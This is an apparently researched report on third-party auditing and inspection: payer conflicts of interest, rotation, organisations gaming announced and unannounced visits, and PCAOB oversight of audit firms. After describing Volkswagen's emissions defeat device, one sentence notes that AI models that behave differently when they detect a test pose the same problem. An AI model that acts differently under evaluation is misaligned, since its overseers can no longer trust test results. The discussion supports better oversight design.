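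Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid (5.9 instead of 6.5). Even a difference this small can matter, because a single violation can be a locked fire exit. In 2012, a fire at a Pakistani factory killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified the factory's working conditions.

The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, where the reform raised the share of readings that auditors reported as over the limit from 17 to 32 percent. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit had less control over it than a plant in Gujarat did. The study also covers only one auditing company, so it can't show what happens when a factory switches to a more lenient one. The choice of payer wasn't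 random either. Short and colleagues' interviews suggested that it did not depend on a factory's record, but the two kinds of audit may have differed in some other way.

The make-up of the audit team mattered too:

| Audit team | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | about 0.14 more per audit |
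| All women, compared with all men | about 5% more |
| Women and men, compared with all men | 7% more |

Teams with more experience also reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference. The training courses seemed to help more than formal education, perhaps because they covered practical skills such as spotting a falsified payroll.

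In interviews, auditors told Short and colleagues that most workers in these factories were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors. If that explains the difference between teams, the finding may not apply to an industry where the evidence comes mainly from instruments or computer logs.

Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this study had no back-checks, so it measures the number of violations auditors reported rather than the actual number. A team that reports more might be more thorough or more pedantic. The auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so stricter teams are less likely to have been sent to worse factories.

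### Competition and credit ratings

Competition usually pushes businesses to give customers what they want, which is a problem when the customer wants to pass a test. A garage that tests car emissions loses little by failing a car if it is the only garage in town. If it has ten rivals nearby, the car's owner may go elsewhere for next year's test and any repairs. Short and colleagues cite Bennett and colleagues (2013) as evidence that auditors are more lenient when they face more competition. They also cite Pierce and Toffel (2013), who found more leniency where auditors had lucrative opportunities to sell customers something else.

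A government that licenses many auditors to bring prices down may therefore get cheaper but less honest audits. This fits Gujarat's old system, where strong competition had pushed prices below the cost of doing the work.

Competition need not have this effect. Some customers, such as a company that wants to convince a sceptical investor, benefit from hiring an auditor known to be strict. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also suggest that a market with a few large auditors may work better, because each has more reputation to lose. But recent American history, they note, shows that this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

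Credit ratings raise the same problem. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues describe two studies of the results. In one, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single agency that both judged bundles of loans sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

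The other study, by Strobl and Xia (2011), compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This is better evidence of a conflict of interest than an average difference between the agencies, which could result from different methods. But it isn't proof, because the companies that bring an agency the most business may also be harder to rate.

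One modest reform is to pay the auditor upfront. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to do this. An agency that already has its fee has less to lose by disappointing the issuer, although it may still want the issuer's future business.

### Assignment by a regulator and pooled fees

The Gujarat results are a strong argument for not letting the company being audited choose its auditor. The simplest alternative is for a regulator to draw an auditor at random from a list of qualified ones. A random draw that officials can't override also protects against corrupt regulators sending lenient auditors to favoured companies.

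The main drawback of random assignment is a poorer match between auditor and site. A specialist in textile dyes may know little about pharmaceutical waste. The regulator can reduce this problem by drawing only from qualified auditors, but in a specialised field only two might qualify, and choosing randomly between them adds little independence if both know the client well. Assignment also needs a competent regulator. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 approved posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in 2025.

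Pooled fees break the financial link between auditor and auditee, because every company pays into a fund and the fund pays the auditors. Companies still bear the cost, so taxpayers need not, but someone has to set the price. If it is too low, auditors will skip measurements, and if it is too high, companies will overpay. A flat fee also gives auditors a reason to spend as little time as possible on the largest and most complicated sites, which may be the most dangerous. A fee that rises with the size of the site would reduce that incentive.

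Nobody has shown that companies would willingly pay into such a fund, since the researchers in Gujarat raised the money themselves. A pool can also make auditors dependent on the regulator. If the regulator controls the fund and the assignments, auditors may hesitate to report problems that embarrass it, such as a hazard that its own inspectors missed. An independent body could run the fund instead, and some AI audit proposals might use this option.

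If a pool is politically impossible, a cheaper alternative is to let the client pay a fixed fee directly to an auditor it did not choose, as Gujarat now does. This removes most of the auditor's incentive to please the client. The client could still offer a bribe or delay payment, so the fee should be due before the audit starts.

### Rotation

Rotation requires an auditee to change auditors after a set number of years. This limits how familiar the two become and how much the auditor gains by keeping one client happy. In the earlier example, a client that must leave after two more years is worth $2,000 to the auditor instead of $5,000. If the auditor can replace the clients it loses, its licence is still worth about $50,000, so a false pass is profitable only if the chance of detection is below 4 percent, down from 10 percent.

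Rotating auditors works only if new clients don't choose auditors for their leniency. If they do, an auditor who writes a strict report still loses future business from other companies. That may be why Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting under the old system. Rotation is therefore a weak substitute for taking away the auditee's choice of auditor.

Rotation also wastes expertise. A new auditor has to learn how the site works, and managers of auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending back the same people could make an audit faster and cheaper. In the factory study, audits that included a returning auditor still reported 4 percent fewer violations, which suggests that the disadvantages of familiarity slightly outweighed the benefits. But these were fairly standard checks, such as whether aisles were blocked or toilets adequate. Familiarity could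 easily help more than it hurts where an auditor needs a year to understand the accounts or the software. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year in such cases.

A common compromise is to replace most of the team and keep one person for continuity. The factory study gives some reason to be cautious about this, because it counted a team as familiar if even one member had visited before. In some cases, training may work better than rotation. By the study's figures, about two extra courses for the best-trained member would offset the loss from sending someone back.

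It also matters whether the individual auditors rotate or the whole firm does. The factory study supports changing the individuals, since the auditing company stayed the same throughout. Changing the firm loses more expertise but does more to reduce the financial incentive, because a firm that sends new staff still wants to keep the client. California's greenhouse gas rules require companies to change their verification firm every six years. Three former chairs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, supported compulsory rotation of audit firms for listed companies. Congress left it out of its 2002 reform and set up public oversight of audit firms instead.

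### Letting buyers or insurers pay

A buyer usually has more reason than the supplier to want an accurate audit. A brand can suffer badly if a supplier's factory burns down, and the factory study found that auditors reported more violations when the brand paid. But a brand that depends on a cheap supplier may prefer not to know about the supplier's problems. When a factory supplies twenty brands, each brand has a reason to let the others pay for the audit, or all twenty may send auditors to check the same fire exits. The brands could share one audit and its cost, provided the factory does not choose the auditor.

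Buyers are also a poor choice to hire the auditor when the people at risk are not the customers. A company that buys cheap chemicals loses little if the supplier's plant pollutes a river hundreds of miles away.

An insurer that must pay for accidents has a financial reason to want accurate audits. In principle, that makes insurers a good choice to pay auditors, but neither the Gujarat experiment nor the factory study tested this. An insurer competing for customers might also go easy on them, especially if serious accidents are so rare that the cost of leniency may not appear for years. Insurers also have little reason to pay to find hazards that their policies don't cover, such as the AI-related harms that some insurers exclude.

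## What the auditor sees, and how organisations prepare for the visit

Even an auditor with no reason to please the client will write a misleading report if the site looks safer during the visit than it normally is. Some preparation does lasting good, as when a hospital repairs a fire door before a survey. Gaming, by contrast, improves the assessed result without improving the safety that the result should measure.

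Decoupling means keeping a standard's documents without changing daily practice. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because managers may believe that staff follow the written procedures.

### Ways to look safer than usual

The simplest tactic is to improve conditions just before the inspectors arrive. American nursing homes used to report their own staffing for a short period around their yearly government inspection. Since 2016 they have had to submit daily payroll data, which showed lower staffing than the homes had reported, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Physician's Weekly reports that staffing rose in the week before an inspection, peaked during it and then dropped. These inspections are typically unannounced, so the early rise suggests that many homes could guess when inspectors would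 come.

Organisations can also change what an inspector sees. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes responded to inspections by adding staff, admitting fewer people and temporarily discharging more residents. Nearly all of these changes ended as soon as the inspection did. The ratings still predicted which homes were better, as we would expect if most homes made similar temporary changes. An inspection can therefore help a family choose between two homes even if it leads the government to overestimate the quality of both.

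Some organisations coach their staff before an audit. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007), an employee at a Canadian car parts factory said that training came only two or three days before the certification audit, so that workers would know something when the auditors arrived. American hospitals often train staff in "survey readiness", according to AcademyHealth. Such coaching is gaming only if staff learn the answers without learning the practices being audited.

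A factory might go further and falsify its records, for example by showing the auditor a payroll with shorter hours than its employees worked. Auditors can falsify results too, as in Gujarat, where the pollution readings they reported bunched just below the legal limit.

Finally, a company can build a product that behaves well only under test. Volkswagen did this with about 11 million diesel cars. Their software used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to detect a laboratory emissions test, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. US regulators made the cheating public in 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on the road with portable equipment. The laboratory readings were accurate, so repeating the test more carefully would not have exposed the problem.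 Testers needed either to measure ordinary driving or to design a test that the software could not detect. AI models that behave differently when they detect a test create the same difficulty.

### Certified factories that do not follow their own procedures

Boiral interviewed 82 people at nine Canadian industrial sites that had held ISO 14001 certificates for at least two years. About half of the ordinary employees said that staff rarely consulted the documents and often did not follow them. Around 80 percent of all interviewees, including some environmental managers, could not outline their site's environmental policy or objectives. Most sites had sought the certificate because head office wanted it. One employee at a mine said that before an audit, the people responsible for the system "spend whole nights preparing the documents".

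Boiral also checked what managers said against the sites' pollution records. At an aluminium smelter, environmental staff credited the certificate with reducing harm, but emissions of fluorides and dust per tonne of metal had risen since certification, after falling in the years before. A lumber company cut its use of chemicals by 73 percent through programmes it introduced with the standard, but its main environmental problems, such as accidental spills, did not clearly improve. Nine sites are too few to show how common decoupling is, and most belonged to large companies that adopted the standard early.

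Aravind and Christmann (2011) tested whether the quality of ISO 14001 implementation affects pollution. Certified facilities as a whole did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only those that implemented the standard well performed better. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes the poor implementers as firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems.

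Companies that implemented the standard well may have polluted less to begin with, so this doesn't prove that following the standard reduces pollution. But both groups held the same certificate, so a customer could not use it to tell them apart. The finding may also help explain why studies of certified management systems disagree. If only the firms that use the system benefit, the average effect in each study will depend on how many of them it includes.

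### Fewer deaths while surveyors are in the hospital

The Joint Commission moved to unannounced hospital surveys in 2006. Hospitals had told it they might otherwise keep "ramping up" for each visit, according to Hospital Peer Review's *JCAHO announces upcoming shift to unannounced surveys*. The change also let researchers study what happens when surveyors arrive in a week the hospital did not choose.

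*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compares 244,787 admissions during survey weeks with 1,462,339 admissions in the three weeks before and after. It uses Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Ordinary weeks | Survey weeks | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
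|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.21% | 7.03% | 0.12 points lower (0.01 to 0.22) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | 0.38 points lower (0.03 to 0.74) |

The adjusted difference is about one death for every 830 admissions, or one for every 260 at major teaching hospitals. When the researchers shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, the real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5 percent of the changes the shuffled dates produced. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, although the confidence interval includes effects close to zero. The intervals for all hospitals and teaching hospitals also overlap, so the larger benefit at teaching hospitals is less certain than it looks.

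This comparison avoids the selection effect that weakens most hospital studies, because it compares each hospital with itself a few weeks earlier or later. The patients were similar in both periods and the number of admissions did not change significantly, so hospitals are unlikely to have lowered their death rates by turning away the sickest people.

The fall in deaths during surveys may mean that observation improves care, and that hospitals could save more lives with the staff and equipment they already have. But deaths returned to their earlier level once the survey ended, and a hospital surveyed every two years has only about one survey week in a hundred.

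The study doesn't show whether accreditation makes hospitals safer all year. It compares survey weeks with ordinary weeks, so it would miss any benefit that is equal in both, such as staff being a little more careful every week because a surprise visit is possible. It would also miss any improvement prompted by the surveyors' report that took more than three weeks to appear. It is fairly good evidence against an immediate and lasting improvement, since that would have kept deaths lower in the weeks after the visit.

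Nobody knows what the hospitals did differently. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's article from Harvard Medical School, reports no difference in hospital-acquired infections. Better handwashing might have reduced these, so the finding is some evidence against the explanation that staff were following the rules that surveyors check. The researchers suspect that staff were simply more alert. Vineet Arora, who was not involved in the research, suggested in The Rheumatologist that hospitals might have checked prescriptions more carefully before patients went home. To make the improvement permanent, an accreditor would first need to find out which explanation is correct.

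### Do surprise visits find more faults?

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the surveyors and expected the survey on the two days before it. The surveyors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months earlier at the other 12.

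Pairs of surveyors rated each hospital on 113 indicators, producing 16,202 ratings. They found less than full compliance in 4.0 percent of ratings on unannounced visits and 3.5 percent on announced ones. After adjustment, the rate was 0.6 percentage points higher on unannounced visits (95 percent confidence interval −1.3 to 2.5).

Ehlers and colleagues conclude that unannounced surveys were no more effective, but the confidence interval includes an increase of 2.5 percentage points, which would be a useful benefit. From a rate of 3.5 percent, that would mean finding about 70 percent more faults. The trial was designed to detect a doubling, from 5 to 10 percent, and its results make a doubling unlikely. Surveyors also gave the lowest grade on the main four-point scale more often on unannounced visits (1.28 percent of ratings against 0.90 percent), though a few bad wards could account for the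 difference.

A more serious limitation is that the announced hospitals had little reason to prepare. The researchers had agreed that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect accreditation. Many Danish doctors already resented the paperwork, and managers may have decided to do nothing. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how hospitals would use several months' warning of a survey if they could lose their accreditation.

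Two weaker studies suggest that short notice can affect survey results. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017) describes an Australian trial in which 20 healthcare organisations and 7 general practices got two days' notice instead of the usual four months or a year. More of them fell below the pass mark than at their previous announced survey, mostly because of clinical standards, while scores on administrative standards were similar. But the trial was small, had no randomised comparison group and used a shortened set of standards, so the shorter notice may not fully explain the difference.

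In the other study (Fiene, 1996), inspectors made unannounced visits to a random sample of American childcare centres that had had an announced inspection in the previous six months. Centres that had done well did about as well again, while those that had done badly did even worse. Regression to the mean should have made the bad centres look better the second time, so it can't explain the result. Surprise visits may therefore be most useful as a follow-up for organisations that have already performed poorly.

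The American and Danish hospital results are compatible because Barnett and colleagues measured whether care changes while surveyors are present, and the Danish trial measured whether surveyors who arrive unannounced record more faults. Staff in both Danish groups knew surveyors were there once a visit began. If people become more careful within hours of seeing a surveyor, an unannounced visit will miss their ordinary behaviour too. American hospitals also had more at stake, and the fall in deaths did not seem to come from the things surveyors check.

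### How consistent are the auditors?

Two auditors may also judge the same site differently. Ehlers and colleagues call their surveyors' ratings "inevitably rather subjective", although the surveyors used a common tool and attended a two-day seminar on it. Research on restaurant inspections in Florida found that new inspectors reported about 13 to 18 percent more violations than returning inspectors did on their second visit. The global factory audits showed a similar but smaller effect of familiarity.

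Measuring agreement takes some care when faults are rare. Suppose two surveyors each mark 4 percent of items as faulty, entirely at random. They will agree on about 92 percent of items (0.96² + 0.04²), nearly all of them items that both passed. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the surveyors agree on 96 percent of items, kappa is only about 0.48, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A scheme that publishes only the raw percentage can make unreliable surveyors look reliable.

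An auditor can also be inconsistent from one visit to the next. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) covers 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and two counties in Illinois and New Jersey. It compares repeat visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, which removes fixed differences in strictness between inspectors.

Inspectors cited about 3 percent fewer violations with each further inspection they did in a day. At that rate, an inspector's fourth visit of the day would yield about 9 percent fewer citations than the first (1 − 0.9685³). They also cited 5 percent fewer when a visit might run past their usual finishing time. Each additional violation at the last place they visited raised the number cited at the next by 1.5 percent. The analysis allowed for the time of day, and the inspectors thought it unlikely that kitchens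 got cleaner as the day went on.

The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), estimates that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if better schedules removed the effects of a long day and doubled the effect of seeing bad kitchens. Removing fatigue is more practical, because a manager can limit the number of visits per day and put the most dangerous sites first, but can't easily ensure that inspectors visit each kitchen just after seeing a bad one.

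The claimed health benefits are much harder to believe. According to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018), changing inspectors' schedules could prevent 19 million illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospital stays. That is about 40 percent of the national totals Ibanez and Toffel give, which are 48 million foodborne illnesses and 128,000 hospital stays a year. Finding roughly a tenth more violations would be very unlikely to prevent that many.

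### When to visit

A visit can be unannounced and still be predictable. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that American nursing homes relaxed after an inspection, when another was unlikely to come soon, and worked harder as the next one approached. Residents' survival rose and fell in the same pattern. The paper's model suggests that making the timing unpredictable produces as much extra effort as 10 percent more inspections, and that inspectors learn almost as much about quality.

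Completely random timing, however, would leave some sites unvisited for long periods. If every site had a 1 in 52 chance of a visit each week, no manager could count on a month without a visit, but about 13 percent of sites would go two years without one ((51/52)¹⁰⁴ ≈ 0.13). A regulator can avoid this by setting a maximum gap between visits and adding some random ones, including a few soon after the last visit, when managers least expect them.

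Announced visits are still useful when an auditor needs particular people or documents to be available, such as the finance director or a year of maintenance records. Hinchcliff and colleagues recommend keeping announced surveys for such organisational matters and using short-notice visits to look at clinical care. They also warn that insiders can tip off a site before a surprise visit, so as few people as possible should know the date. The Danish surveyors reported that surprise visits drew positive feedback from hospital staff and caused no more inconvenience than announced ones, though some people worry that they make accreditation feel like policing.

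### What to look at, and how

An unannounced visit helps less if the auditor spends it reading documents the organisation has selected. Boiral found decoupling by talking to machine operators as well as managers, and by checking their claims against emissions data. Auditors can do the same if they are allowed to choose the interviewees and records themselves and to hold interviews without a manager present.

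Records that a site creates every day are often better still, because they cover the weeks when no auditor is there. The nursing home payroll data revealed a pattern that no inspector could have seen during a visit. Such records are most reliable when falsifying them would cause other problems, as with a payroll, where a false entry could change someone's wages. Continuous monitoring also reduces privacy and commercial secrecy, so the auditor needs clear limits on what it may copy and share.

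A fixed checklist makes visits easier to compare and gives auditors less room for favouritism, but it also lets the organisation know exactly what to prepare. Choosing items at random can solve much of this problem. Suppose a company neglects 10 of 100 requirements, and an auditor has time to check 20. If the company knows which 20, it can fix any neglected ones among them and pass. If the auditor draws them at random on the day, the chance of finding at least one neglected requirement is about 90 percent.

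Random selection still can't find a hazard that the standard omits. To find those hazards, auditors need time for an open-ended search in which they follow up anything that looks wrong. Different auditors will find different things, so it would be unfair to rank companies by the results. Auditors could sensibly use the checklist for the score and the open-ended search to find hazards that need to be fixed or added to the standard. None of the studies here compares the two approaches directly, so how to divide the time between them is a matter of judgement.

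### Signs that organisations are gaming a scheme

No single sign proves gaming, because each has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | How gaming could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing or repairs increase just before visits | The site is cleaning up for the auditor | Managers use the visit as a deadline for lasting improvements |
| Many readings fall just inside the limit | Someone is altering the numbers | The site runs its equipment close to the limit |
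| A site's own reports look better than automatic records | Staff report selectively | The two sources measure different things |
| Announced visits go much better than surprise ones | Preparation hides faults | Important staff or documents were unavailable |
| Workers give nearly identical answers | Managers have coached them | The training was good |
| Audit scores improve but harm does not fall | Staff meet only the letter of the standard | Harm is too rare to measure, or reporting has improved |

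Further data can often distinguish these explanations. If repairs before a visit reflect lasting improvement, the equipment should still work two months later. Workers who understand a procedure, rather than having memorised it, should be able to apply it to a case they have not rehearsed. A regulator can also divide staffing during the visit by the site's average for the rest of the year. A ratio well above 1 at most sites would suggest that visits are too predictable, while a high ratio at only a few would help the regulator decide where to send inspectors next.

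## Who checks the auditors

The threat of losing their certification did not stop Gujarat's auditors from hiding pollution violations, so a supervisor also needs a good way to discover bad audits.

### Ways to supervise an auditor

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of auditors | Unqualified staff, poor procedures, conflicts of interest | Auditors who are careful only when an assessor is watching |
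| Repeat inspection of the site | Faults that the auditor overlooked or left out | Faults that came or went between visits, and hazards missing from the standard |
| Public inspection of audit firms | Conclusions that the auditor's own files do not support | Invented evidence that looks complete |

Accreditation bodies typically review a certifier's procedures and files and accompany a few of its auditors on visits. Certifiers usually pay for this, so accreditation bodies can face the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit. EU law reduces the problem by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which makes it hard for certifiers to shop around for a lenient one.

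The most direct test of an auditor's work is to repeat the inspection, as in the Gujarat back-checks. This works well for a chimney or a fire door, but a large company's accounts may take an audit team months to examine. Repeating that work would be very expensive, so regulators of financial auditors mostly read the auditor's files instead.

A government can also withdraw an auditor's right to work. This gives auditors a reason to fear detection, though it doesn't detect anything itself. The threat is less credible if there are only a few auditors. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the value of the US stock market, and if one were closed, its clients would have to choose among the other three.

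### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

The best evidence on supervising auditors comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors had mostly regulated themselves until Congress created the board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned that it had hidden large debts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. The law that created the board, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

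The PCAOB sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and punishes violations, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors examine the work behind some of a firm's audits, mostly those they consider risky.

The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the audit firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The accounts may still have been correct. For example, an audit is deficient if the auditor never checked whether a warehouse held the stock on the books, even if all the stock was there.

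The PCAOB publishes these deficiencies but at first keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret. If the firm does not fix the problems within 12 months, the board makes them public, as it did with parts of two reports in September (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but their clients may not learn of a serious weakness for a year or more.

### What changed when inspectors could reach foreign auditors

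American audit firms all came under the new system within a few years, so it is hard to find a comparison group among them. Foreign auditors provide a better one. The board must inspect every firm that audits a US-listed company, wherever the firm is based, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it could not. Those it could inspect gave more going-concern opinions, which are warnings that a company may not survive the coming year. They also reported more material weaknesses, or serious flaws in a company's financial controls. Their clients showed less sign of earnings management, which is using accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother than they are. The two groups did not observably differ before inspections began.

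This design reduces the selection effect, because governments rather than auditors decided which auditors could be inspected. It doesn't remove the effect, since a government that admits foreign inspectors may also be tightening its own rules. Lamoreaux found the benefit both in countries with a local audit regulator and in countries without one, which makes local audit inspections a less likely explanation.

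Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017), in *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality*, studied the period around a foreign auditor's first inspection and found lower abnormal accruals at its clients listed in the United States. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received in cash. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million but has received only $70 million of it in cash, and a statistical model predicts a gap of $20 million for a company of its kind. The remaining $10 million is abnormal. Managers may have inflated the profit, or the model may just fit the business poorly.

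Both results could partly reflect auditors polishing only the work that inspectors were likely to read. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, provide evidence against this. They studied companies in 55 countries whose audits were outside the board's remit because the companies were not listed in the United States. Audit quality at these companies also improved after their auditor's first inspection, and by more than it had under the threat of inspection alone. Audit firms seem to have changed how they worked in general. The larger improvement after an inspection also suggests that a regulator should inspect early instead of relying on the threat of inspection.

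Research on American firms points the same way. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later failed more clients' controls. These included more of the clients whose accounts were in fact wrong, so the increase was not just caution. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2015), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett made use of the different times at which inspections reached different companies. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, as we would expect if investors trusted the figures more.

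Lenders and investors may also have become more willing to fund these companies. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2019) found effects on how foreign companies financed themselves. These effects were larger where no local regulator carried out inspections, and also larger in countries with low corruption and a strong rule of law. Inspections may be more useful where courts will act on what they reveal.

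None of these studies measures how many frauds were prevented. Going-concern opinions and material weaknesses are close to process measures, and a nervous auditor could issue more warnings without being any more accurate. But the studies use several measures with different flaws, and their results mostly agree. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most forms of third-party assessment.

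### Do the inspectors measure the right thing?

Christina Ho, a former member of the board, argues that its inspectors care more about paperwork than about whether audits catch real problems. According to the summary of her case in Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), deficiency rates rose over the past decade while companies had to correct their published accounts much less often. If deficiencies were a good guide to bad auditing, we might expect corrections to have become more common too.

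We would also see this trend if inspectors became stricter and auditors improved in response. Corrections are an imperfect measure too, because someone has to find the error first. Ho's figures can't settle the question, and the foreign studies are better evidence because they have comparison groups. But those studies don't show whether the benefits justify the cost, and Ho notes that the board's budget grew by 40 percent between 2022 and 2025.

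The latest inspection results have raised the opposite worry, that the inspectors have become too lenient. The rates for the Big Four combined are:

| Year of inspection | Audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the last figure. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28 to 5 percent in one year. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the overall fall at 1 in 14,000. His calculation assumes that inspectors looked at similar audits in both years. But they pick most audits by risk, so a change in how they pick could also lower the rate.

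Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, to remove findings. Firms can challenge a draft report in secret. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, while the latest ones were dated over a span of two months, with EY's last. The board's new chair is a retired EY auditor. Kramer admits that the suspicion is speculative.

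Other evidence makes a real improvement more plausible. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that rates also fell at two smaller firms, from 60 to 34 percent at BDO and from 48 to 33 percent at Grant Thornton. Deloitte had a rate of 4 percent in 2020, so very low rates are not new. The board's acting chair had also announced better preliminary results in 2025, before the new members took office, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

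Auditing at the Big Four has probably improved, but nobody outside the process can tell by how much. The board could make the figures easier to interpret by choosing some audits at random each year, as inspectors already do for a few, and publishing those results separately. The board could also publish how many draft findings it removed, though Congress might have to change the confidentiality rules first.

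### The board's powers in late 2026

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a private non-profit corporation that charges fees to listed companies and brokers. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its budget and rules. This makes the board independent of the audit firms it inspects but heavily dependent on the administration in power.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) that PCAOB members were too well protected from dismissal, but it let the board continue, as the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* explains. In June 2026 the Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. A president who dislikes the board's inspections can therefore pressure it through the SEC.

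In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to move the board's work into the SEC. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee* describes the plan's problems under Senate rules, and the final law left the plan out. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent to $362 million, according to CFO Dive.

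Two accountants have challenged the board's disciplinary system in court. One suit disputes the board's funding, appointments and power to judge cases, and the New Civil Liberties Alliance argues in *NCLA Seeks to Stop Public Company Accounting Oversight Board’s Unlawful Prosecutions* (2025) that the accused have a right to a jury. The Trump administration defended the board in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025). In June 2026, an appeal court ruled only that one accountant could not sue anonymously, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

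The board can still set standards, inspect and punish. In November 2026 it set up five new enforcement units, according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026). But it also voted to drop a requirement that the largest firms bring in an outsider to help oversee their quality control, according to *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* (Soyoung Ho). The requirement was part of a new quality-control standard due to take effect on 15 December 2026, and dropping it needs the SEC's approval.

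The chair also wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to decide which audits to examine, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could direct inspectors to real problems and let them cover more audits, but it would also give firms a reason to rate their weakest audits as safe. Selecting some audits at random would limit that risk.

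### Repeat surveys of accredited hospitals

In Medicare's re-checks of accredited hospitals, state inspectors carry out a full survey within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. CMS then calculates a disparity rate:

disparity rate = re-checks in which the state cited a serious deficiency and the accreditor cited nothing comparable ÷ all re-checks

The 42 percent disparity rate for fiscal year 2019 is a minimum for the share of seriously deficient hospitals that accreditors missed. That share is usually higher, because the rate's denominator also includes hospitals where the state found nothing serious. The gap can be large. A 2004 report on hospital accreditation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covered 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had re-checked. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 hospitals, and the Joint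 Commission had missed them in 123 of those. The disparity rate was 25 percent (123 of 500), but the Joint Commission had failed to identify 78 percent of the hospitals with serious deficiencies (123 of 157).

The disparity rate can also be unfair to an accreditor with worse clients. Suppose two accreditors each miss half of the deficient hospitals they visit. If 20 percent of the first one's hospitals are deficient, its disparity rate is 10 percent. If 80 percent of the second one's hospitals are deficient, its rate is 40 percent, although its surveyors are just as good. A regulator comparing accreditors should therefore also publish the share of deficient hospitals that each one missed.

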